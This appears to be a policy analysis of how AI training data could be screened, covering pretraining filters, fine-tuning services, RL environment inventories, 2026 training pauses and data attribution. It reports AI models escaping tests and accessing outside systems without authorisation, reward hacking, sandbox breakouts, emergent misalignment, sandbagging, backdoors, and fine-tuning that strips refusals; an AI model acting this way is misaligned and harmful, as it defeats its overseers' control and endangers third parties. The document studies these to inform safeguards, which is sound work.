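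If the protein trend applied to language models, computing could become a more serious obstacle to recovering filtered capabilities, though probably not a decisive one. A twentyfold increase in model size, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the computing needed for recovery by a factor of about 30 to 80. Extending that trend to a model of 120 billion parameters gives a cost between $3,000 and $18,000. This projection is crude because it spans a fortyfold gap in size and moves from proteins to text, but a small company or a determined individual could afford even the upper figure.

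### What happens with large models that search and reason

The one study here of a large reasoning model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), found little benefit from reducing biology data. The researchers worked at OpenAI and tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI had filtered the model's pretraining data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction but was about equally good at general tasks. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as its general ability would suggest.

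*Deep Ignorance* tested something different, which may explain why its findings appear to conflict with this result. A model may still learn most of a subject from half of a dataset. Rathi and Radford's results on labelling errors suggest the same. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in ways that cancelled out the effect of the missing data. The result is therefore good evidence against thinning out biology text as a safeguard, but weak evidence against thoroughly removing the hazardous part.

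Wallace and colleagues also suggest, more reassuringly, that if halving the biology data made little difference, an attacker might gain little by putting the removed half back.

OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, using reinforcement learning, biology tasks and a web browser. It assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. The model improved substantially on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused, though it remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. But OpenAI had no unfiltered copy of gpt-oss to train in the same way, so the experiment can't show whether filtering limited the model's abilities at all. Both models date from 2025, and much more capable ones now exist.

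The Deep Ignorance models are even further from current practice. They weren't trained as assistants, couldn't search the web and didn't write out their reasoning. Their training stopped soon after the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test. A leading model might find the missing papers, or work out their contents from the general biology a filter leaves in. Or it might need so much tacit laboratory knowledge to be useful that losing a few documents would matter. None of these studies compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a leading model.

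The obvious experiment is to train two leading models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and give both a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues trained their small models under a $476,000 computing contract, but only a few companies could afford to run the experiment with leading models. Several of those companies have said that they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that none had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it measured the effect. A company could spend far less by training pairs of small models and extrapolating to larger ones, but that would work only if the trend continued once models could search and reason well enough to fill in what the filter had removed.

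## Can fine-tuning data be screened?

A company that runs the fine-tuning can screen the data, whether the data are its own or a customer's. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can enforce screening. Even when a company can read the data, it can't reliably tell from their content how they will change the model, so a mandate would also need to require testing the model after fine-tuning.

### Who could be made to screen

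Screening is easiest when a developer fine-tunes its own model, because the developer chooses the data, runs the training and has the model from before and after. One expert spending five minutes per example could also read a set of 10,000 examples in about five months.

A duty on the developer could cover the developer's later fine-tuning without a separate rule. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run and including all later development by the provider or on its behalf, even after release. A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle, so it can't escape its duties by calling a fine-tuned version a new model.

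In the second case, a customer uploads a dataset to a fine-tuning service. The host trains the model and lets the customer use it, but keeps the weights. The host can therefore inspect the data, refuse the job, test the model and withdraw access later, which makes it the obvious party to hold responsible. The customer knows more about what the model is for, so a law could also require the customer to state that purpose.

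The host may not be the company that built the model. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A mandate that applied only to developers might not cover such a host.

The third case is an open-weight model, which people can train on their own computers without anyone else seeing the data. A law could require them to screen it, and a company with a reputation to protect might comply. But a regulator would usually not know about the training, and someone planning an attack would have no reason to report it.

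Even the modified models that people publish are too numerous to inspect closely. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a count of more than 900,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face, many of which appear to be modified versions of others.

The original developer can still filter the pretraining data before release or keep the weights private, though restoring filtered knowledge has so far taken little computing power. Williams and colleagues expect governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks from later modification. They think direct rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

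### What fine-tuning services check

According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illicit acts. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the customer from deploying the model and names the category.

No category is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks, though "illicit" could cover instructions for building a bomb. The categories also describe a model's outputs rather than its capabilities. A model fine-tuned on detailed virology protocols could pass in every category, as long as it still refused requests for illegal help.

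Microsoft screened both fine-tuning data and fine-tuned models on its Azure cloud service, according to its documentation from March 2025. Software scanned the customer's data during upload, and the job failed if the scan found harmful content above a set severity level. The customer was told which categories had failed, such as hate, self-harm and violence in Microsoft's sample message. The customer paid nothing for the failed job and could try again with corrected data. After training, Microsoft tested the model for harmful responses before the customer could deploy it.

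Telling customers why a job failed helps honest ones fix their data, but it also helps dishonest ones learn what the filter catches. A host could limit this by capping failed attempts and reviewing accounts that keep failing.

These checks can also change without warning. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a dataset of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them had passed OpenAI's tests and later failed them with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent a recurrence. One complaint can't show how common the problem is. But whoever runs a legally required test would need to record which version they used, so that a customer could appeal and a regulator could repeat the result.

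OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's timeline, organisations that had never used the platform lost access in May 2026, and those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it in July. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI will keep each existing fine-tuned model available until it retires the underlying model, which for GPT-4.1 is due on 14 January 2027.

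These restrictions stop a stranger from opening an account and starting to train, but they depend on a customer's history with the service rather than on proof of identity. A mandate could require hosts to verify their customers' identities. A host could then ask why a logistics company was uploading toxicology papers, or notice that one person was behind several failed accounts. But strict checks, or the closure of a hosted service, could push customers towards open-weight models, where nobody can enforce screening.

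### How harmless-looking data can change a model

Checking a dataset's content works well if the data that cause harmful effects look harmful, but often they don't. Evidence of this goes back to *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), in which Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

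Qi and colleagues found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on just 10 explicitly harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction. A content check should catch examples like these. But training on ordinary instruction-following datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened refusals in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, though less severely. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may forget some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it.

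Both models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ today. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a model will keep refusing harmful requests after a customer fine-tunes it. A dataset can be harmful as a whole even if each item passes screening.

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the data, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

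In a comparison dataset, the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code, such as a computer security class. Training on those examples did not produce the broad misalignment, even though the code was just as insecure. Scanning only the code would not have distinguished the two datasets.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven: a model may do badly on some questions and well on others. They tried several learning schedules for one narrow task, hoping to find one that taught the task without causing misalignment elsewhere. No strong run learned the task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere, so a host probably can't solve the problem by changing the schedule.

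They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this holds up, a host might be able to choose the most revealing test questions in advance. The finding also suggests that the outcome depends partly on the original model, so a regulator should be wary of approving a dataset once for use on any model.

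Subliminal learning is even harder to catch by reading the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although owls never appeared in the training data.

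Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to training with LoRA add-ons. If that is right, whether the student picks up the trait depends on how the host trains it as well as on the data, and a different training method might prevent it. But the paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so it is hard to know whether the explanation also covers the OpenAI models.

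In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait generally passed only between models built on the same base model, so a record of which model generated the data is more useful than a close reading of the numbers. China's data standard already calls for such a record, though for other reasons.

All three effects concern a model's behaviour, such as a preference for owls, more than its hazardous knowledge. None of these experiments showed a model learning from unrelated data how to make a weapon. Someone who wants to teach a model virology will usually need data about virology, which a screen has a reasonable chance of recognising. The exception is knowledge that a model pieces together from scattered hints, as in the experiment with the hidden city.

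Changes in behaviour from fine-tuning still matter for a mandate, because weakening a model's refusals exposes any hazardous knowledge it already has. The damage is smaller if the developer also filtered the pretraining data.

### Testing the model as well as the data

A host can deal with part of this problem by testing the model after fine-tuning. The tests may reveal weaker refusals or a dangerous new ability even if every training example looked harmless.

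It is hard to replace the test with a prediction of what fine-tuning will do. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider whether a provider could calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will arrive soon. Their study for the Commission's research service proposes comparing the original and modified models directly, or using indicators that are easier to measure, such as the amount of computing and data. Researchers must first establish that these indicators predict changes in behaviour.

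In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer test the base model on standard benchmarks and that the customer test the modified model in its intended setting. If the developer kept a copy of the base model, it could check whether a harmful answer came from its own work or from the customer's changes.

This division makes sense for an ordinary product. A hospital knows better than OpenAI what its medical assistant has to get right. But the host seems better placed than the customer to test for weapons capabilities, because few customers have the expertise or the secure test questions. A customer that wanted a dangerous model would also have an incentive to report that it had passed.

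Even a test that compares hazardous capability before and after training could miss problems. Emergent misalignment is uneven, so a short test might include only questions on which the model behaves well. Qi and colleagues also warn about backdoors, where a model behaves normally until a particular input triggers different behavior. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger may see nothing wrong.

Screening the data is still worthwhile. It can stop an obviously hazardous job before the host spends anything on training, and it may reveal what the customer is trying to do. If a later test shows that the model has become unexpectedly better at virology, the host can also search the dataset for the cause.

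### The EU's computing threshold

Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

If a company can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one without. A company that passes the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and meet all the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification.

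The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They don't specify who is responsible when a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service. According to a footnote, control of the weights may be an important factor. Because the host normally keeps the weights, a regulator could argue that a developer running its own service is modifying its own model, and that its existing duties cover the fine-tuned version.

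The threshold is very high compared with the training that matters here. For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training data, so a modifier would need about a third as much data as the original developer used to reach it. The Deep Ignorance models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so a third would be about 183 billion. The attack that restored much of their missing biothreat knowledge used about 300 million, roughly one six-hundredth of that amount. These models are too small for the EU's rules on general-purpose models, but fine-tuning a larger model in the same proportions would also fall far below the threshold.

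Removing a model's refusals can take even less. Qi and colleagues did it with 10 examples. Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. They cite research in which most of the enhancements made after training, including fine-tuning, raised test scores more than training with five times as much computing power would have.

The European Commission chose a simple threshold because a small company can often estimate how much computing it uses, whereas measuring a change in systemic risk is difficult and expensive. It says the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. It accepts that few modifications may meet the threshold now and says it may change its approach as modifiers use more computing.

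The Commission also argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the threshold will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the provider should account for smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. A provider that hosts its model can do this by checking each fine-tuning job, but one that releases the weights would have to anticipate the worst that anyone could do with a small dataset and decide before release whether the risk was acceptable.

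Hacker and Holweg see a gap if the law places no duty on the modifier. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. The original provider didn't do the fine-tuning, and if the modifier doesn't count as a provider, nobody has to assess the new model's risks. The same could happen with a dataset on dangerous pathogens, although the original provider's duty to anticipate small modifications would close part of the gap.

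Williams and colleagues propose combining a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", in which a modifier considers whether its changes create or increase a risk. They also favour mixing specific criteria with a more general one, which could cover modifiers who have reason to believe that they have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. Either approach could catch a small but dangerous fine-tuning job that the EU's indicator misses. But the modifier would have to judge its own work, and many small companies wouldn't know how. For a screening mandate, the subject of the data would probably be a better trigger than the amount of computing. The mandate could exempt a company training a model on customer-service emails but require one training on pathogen research to report it and test the result, however small the dataset.

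## What can be screened in reinforcement learning?

A developer can screen the tasks, graders and tools it uses in reinforcement learning (RL), and the model's attempts at those tasks. But the model gains much of its new skill by practising, so there may be no hazardous document to remove. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused and reviewed some of this training in 2026, though they were mainly looking for cheating and escapes rather than dangerous skills.

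### One training cycle

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing software. The developer sets a task in which the model has to find and fix the fault that makes an old version of a public program crash on certain inputs. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a copy of the code and a command line. It reads the files, tries inputs until one crashes the program, edits the code and submits a repair. The grader is a short program that awards 1 point if the crash is gone and everything else still works, and 0 otherwise.

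The last step is to adjust the model. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The algorithm then changes the model's weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Over thousands of tasks, the model can become reliable at things it could do only occasionally before.

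In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it has just written itself. The grader only has to check whether the answer succeeds, so nobody has to write a good answer for the model to copy. When a developer fine-tunes a model on examples, a person or another model must write the answers before training, so a screener can read them.

The danger of an environment depends partly on the model being trained. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task with this method. An environment for breaking into servers could therefore be harmless for a weak model but become dangerous once a later model occasionally succeeds. A developer that classified its environments only once would miss this change.

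Documents still matter for screening in some subjects. It is easy to write a program that checks whether a model has gained control of a server, but much harder to write one that checks whether a plan for growing a virus would work. The developer would probably need an expert or another model to judge the plan against a written answer key. That key could be as hazardous as any paper in the pretraining data, and a screener could find and remove it.

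### Does practice at repair also teach attack?

To exploit a software fault, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, find the weak point and write an input that triggers it. The model practised all of this while learning to make repairs. The attacker must then take steps that a repairer doesn't, such as turning a crash into control of the computer, moving to other machines and avoiding detection. Excluding explicitly offensive tasks would remove practice at these later steps but not at the earlier ones.

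A developer could measure how much of the gain in attack ability would remain under a ban on attack tasks by training three copies of the same model. One copy would get no security tasks, another only repair tasks, and the third both repair and attack tasks. The developer would then test all three on attack tasks that none of them had seen. If they scored 20%, 50% and 60%, the ban would leave 30 of the 40 points gained, or three quarters. If the second copy scored 25% instead, the ban would leave 5 points, or an eighth.

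These scores are invented. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) both describe RL safeguards at length, but neither reports a comparison of this kind, so they give no direct evidence of how much defensive training improves offensive skill.

There is some indirect evidence that the skills overlap. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems to find weaknesses, and in the process it found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI disclosed it, and Brotli's developers released updated versions. But the discovery doesn't show whether training a model on repairs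 makes it a better attacker.

Offensive and repair tasks share the same early steps, so banning offensive tasks may not remove most of the risk. Banning repair training as well would harm defenders, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It seems better to allow repair training, record it as potentially hazardous and test what the model learns from it.

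### What a regulator could ask developers to check

A regulator could start by requiring developers to list every RL environment and give each one a hazard class. Anthropic already has some of the processes this would need. It automatically reviews all its environments before and during training, and requires them to meet an agreed specification. But the reviews check for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating, and Anthropic doesn't mention a hazard class.

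OpenAI has a similar but less detailed register of research jobs. Its Control Room system gives every job an ID, and a job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). However, a single job could train a model in many environments, so a regulator couldn't tell from the ID alone what the model had practised.

The inventory should describe the grader as well as the task, because the same files can be used to train different behavior. For the program that crashes on certain inputs, one grader could award a point for repairing it, and another could award a point for using the crash to take control of the computer. Training with the latter would teach the model to attack computers.

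Companies currently review graders to stop models from cheating, rather than to screen for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI recommends that developers use both AI agents and people to check RL datasets, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also says that automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since this could teach the model to evade monitoring. A reviewer screening for capabilities would also need to ask what skill the grader rewards when it works as intended.

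The tools and network access a model has during training can also indicate what skill it is learning. A model with a network scanner and several practice servers is probably learning something different from a model with a text editor. Since October 2026, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without live internet access. They practise browsing on stored copies of web pages instead, as The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* explains.

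Reviewers could also read samples of the model's attempts. OpenAI already uses software to monitor all RL training that involves tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. The software inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. The software checks for problems such as unauthorised access and data theft, whereas a capability reviewer would want to know whether the model had learned a new attack, even if the task permitted it.

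A developer could go further and discard hazardous attempts before using the rest to adjust the model. But any attack that the classifier missed would still earn points, so training might favour attacks that the classifier doesn't recognise. Anthropic had a related concern about the classifier it built to catch escapes from RL environments, and modified that classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection.

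The attempts show what the model did in training, but a developer also needs to test what it can now do elsewhere. An older edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares three companies' policies. It found that the policies provided for capability tests during training and before and after release, and set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Capability tests measure the whole model, so a developer would need to do further work to trace a gain in capability to a particular environment.

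A stopping rule is useful only if someone can carry it out. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring system detected that a research model had found a way to reach an outside chatbot, and a person acknowledged the alert. The run didn't stop automatically, and staff shut it down about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI's kill switch, called Control Room, can now stop a job within 35 seconds of an instruction, and if Control Room itself fails, all requests to run a model are denied.

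A rule about capability gains wouldn't need to work in seconds, because a developer can go back to a saved copy of the model. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it undid three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating, which let it resume from a copy that hadn't learned the behaviour. The same remedy should work for an unwanted skill, though a developer that tests less often may have to discard more training.

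### A hypothetical inventory entry

The table shows what an entry for the software-repair environment might contain. "Current practice" means Anthropic or OpenAI already does something similar, and "proposal" means neither company describes doing it in its account of the 2026 changes.

| Item | Hypothetical entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find and repair faults in 3,000 old versions of public programs | Current practice to review tasks for defects |
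| Hazard class | Medium, because the model must trigger each fault before repairing it | Proposal |
| Grader | A program that awards 1 point if the crash is gone and other tests pass | Current practice to review graders for cheating, but not for the skill they reward |
| Tools and network | Command line, code editor and stored documentation, with no live internet | Current practice to restrict access |
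| Samples of attempts | A security specialist reads 200 each week, half chosen at random and half flagged by software | Current practice to monitor for misbehaviour, while reading for new attack skills is a proposal |
| Capability tests | 1,000 unseen attack tasks at the start and after every tenth of the run | Current practice to test during training, but this schedule is a proposal |
| Stopping rule | Pause if the attack score rises more than 5 percentage points above its starting level | Proposal |

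Suppose the model scores 22% on the attack tasks at the start and 31% at the third check. The rule requires a pause, but the rise could have come from any of the environments in the run. The developer repeats the training from the saved starting copy, without the repair environment. The score reaches only 25%, so about 6 of the 9 points seem to depend on that environment.

The developer could then drop the environment, or keep it and restrict who can use the finished model for security work. If the second run had also reached 31%, dropping the environment would not have helped, and the cause might have been ordinary programming practice. For a developer with hundreds of environments, repeating the run without each one would be impractical, so the developer would probably have to test them in groups.

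The rule compares each score with the starting level because a score could rise 2 points at each of ten checks, 20 points in total, without ever breaking a 5-point limit on the rise between checks. The hazard class should also change if the model learns more than the reviewer expected.

### What the companies paused in 2026

Anthropic's largest review of RL environments began before the incidents that made such training a public issue. In spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it began a pause of about a month on all changes to the environments it used to train its commercial models. It flagged more than 10% of these environments for problems that included broken tasks, incorrect settings and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing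 them.

The review still missed some problems. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. This would also be a serious difficulty for a screening mandate. A developer with a good classifier might still fail because its reviewers had too many flags to deal with or wanted to keep an environment that was improving the model.

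The pauses later in the year followed security incidents. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. Anthropic then found three incidents in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computers. All of these incidents happened during testing rather than training, but both companies also tightened their RL training.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. According to a company statement in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the pauses gave it time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. By 31 August, most of the training had resumed, but Anthropic was still holding back some high-risk environments until people had reviewed them, and others until it had an improved classifier.

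OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The main reasons it gave were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. After the incident, it also reviewed each research job before letting it resume. When it described these changes on 18 August, its largest planned RL run and many other jobs were still on hold.

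The September escape led to another pause, which lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed RL training on its most advanced models on 1 October, after further security tests, software fixes and improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents had found weaknesses in nearly all the remaining services that connected the training systems to the outside. OpenAI therefore decided to run this training without live internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

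Anthropic has since delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks. It says the decision was unrelated to any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Containing a model and limiting what it learns

Most of these measures contain a model while it trains, either by stopping it from reaching real computers or by alerting staff when it tries. Containment is essential if a model is practising attacks, but it doesn't make the model any worse at them. A model that learned to break into practice servers in a perfectly sealed sandbox would still have the skill when the company released it.

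Anthropic's checks for cheating and broken tasks don't screen for capability either. A well-designed environment for writing cyberattacks could easily pass them. Fixing a flawed one might make the model a better attacker, because the grader would then reward only attacks that worked.

OpenAI came closer to a capability rule in August, when it slowed down partly because of evidence of the model's cyber skill. This fits its *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the Critical level. But OpenAI responded mainly with stronger security, monitoring and alignment training (training the model to behave as intended). It did not report removing any environments for teaching the model too much about attacking computers.

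Checking environments for cheating can still reduce the danger from skills a model already has. Anthropic deliberately trained one of its larger models on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model would break out of its sandbox, attack other companies' systems and give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations. This is good evidence that flawed environments can make a model more willing to cause harm, although it comes from the company's own test of a single model. It doesn't show that the environments made the model more capable of causing harm.

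Tests of the finished model might not catch such a problem. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment of its security incidents that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added tests for this behaviour and renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage it.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to release, and it counts training as part of development.

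OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies this idea to RL. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. It treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards, because new abilities are too complex for the rigour possible in aviation or nuclear power.

Under the guidelines, the documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague outside the training team would write a "dissent report" on weaknesses in the argument, and the team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case. Any one of them could stop the run, according to the Chinese financial journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If someone later found a problem that might invalidate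 the case, such as a new software flaw, the company would immediately begin a plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI was already applying the guidelines when it published them. By November, it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also agreed to give four outside assessors access to resources such as training data and saved copies of models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough but thought that following them fully would be a great improvement.

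These documents could conveniently include a capability screen. A regulator could require the developer to list the hazardous skills that a run might improve, attach the inventory of environments and state what test result would stop the training. The colleague writing the dissent report could then check, for example, whether the developer had classed an environment as "repair" when its grader rewarded attacks. The requirements that the Indian Express and 卜 describe include none of these additions.

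OpenAI has since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass set capability limits. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers often use RL to improve such reasoning, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss much of what a model gains from this training.

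## How could a rule tell that training materially improves a hazardous capability?

A developer can measure whether a whole stage of training has made a model more dangerous if the change is large. Showing that one dataset caused the change is much harder, and predicting it before training is harder still. A legal test of "material" improvement would probably have to consider both the subject of the data, which a developer can check in advance, and the results of tests on trained models.

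### Four tests a rule could use

| Test | What it measures | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden topics | Whether the data cover a listed subject | Low, because software can check everything | Subject is only a rough guide to effect |
| Expert judgement of each item | How useful a specialist thinks the item would be to an attacker | High, because specialists read slowly | Specialists can't see how a model will combine items |
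| Small models trained with and without the data | The capability gain in those small models | Moderate for one dataset, prohibitive for thousands | A larger model may gain more |
| Full model tested before and after a training stage | The capability gain from the whole stage | Modest compared with the training itself | The result comes after training and doesn't identify the data responsible |

A developer knows in advance what a topic list covers, but like a keyword filter, the list can treat a history of nerve agents and a working recipe alike. METR's *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for companies with less capable models, uses a looser version in which the company checks that it hasn't trained its models on biological data more heavily than is typical for a large language model. This avoids arguments over individual documents but could miss a small, unusually potent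 dataset.

A specialist can tell a history of a dangerous technology from instructions for making it. To make specialists' judgements consistent enough for a law, a regulator would need written criteria and a way to settle disagreements. Even then, the specialists would be judging how useful a document is to a person, and a model may learn something different from it.

A developer can measure the effect directly by training small models with and without the data, but small models may be too weak to show it. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, a developer that had tested only the smallest protein models would have missed how much viral data help larger ones rank viral mutations. Testing several sizes and extending the trend to larger models is safer, though some abilities seem to appear with little warning. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's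 chief scientist says it wasn't obvious in advance at what stage of improvement the company's models would gain their new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

Testing the full model avoids this extrapolation. It works best for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where the developer already has a capable model to compare the result with. Pretraining starts without one, so the developer would have to use a model from an earlier generation, which also differs in size and design. The model may also do worse on a test than it could in real use, a problem known as sandbagging. OpenAI says it would respond by finding a testing method that overcomes this, or by assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

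### Tracing a capability to particular examples

Data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a given model behavior. The direct method is to retrain the model without one example and see what changes, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls this computationally infeasible in most cases.

Influence functions use an already trained model to estimate how much a training example helped it with a test question. They use two gradients, which list how the model's error changes as each weight changes. One gradient, *a*, is for the test question, and the other, *b*, is for the training example. If both errors fall when the weights move in the same direction, learning the example probably helped with the question. A matrix, *H*, accounts for how sharply the model's overall error curves in each direction. For a model trained on *n* examples,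 removing this example should increase the error on the test question by about (1/*n*) × *a*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*b*. A positive result means the example helped.

For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have a billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. These now run on large language models, but their results aren't reliable enough for a legal test. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation, found that the examples with the highest estimated influence were relevant on average but didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for. The results varied with the property, the size of the model and the approximation. An example can rank highly because it shares some other feature with the question. A harmless exam paper might rank highly for a question about a toxin because it has the same layout.

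A mandate would rely on removing the data, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effect of removing data from a language model's training or changing how heavily it was weighted. Influence functions also assume a tiny change to the training data, while a hazardous fact may appear in hundreds of documents, so removing any one of them would make almost no difference.

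Attribution still seems useful for investigations. If a model does unexpectedly well on a test of a hazardous capability, a developer could use influence scores to choose a few thousand documents for specialists to read, then train small models with and without them to check the result. A low influence score shouldn't be enough to clear a document.

### When a measured gain could be chance

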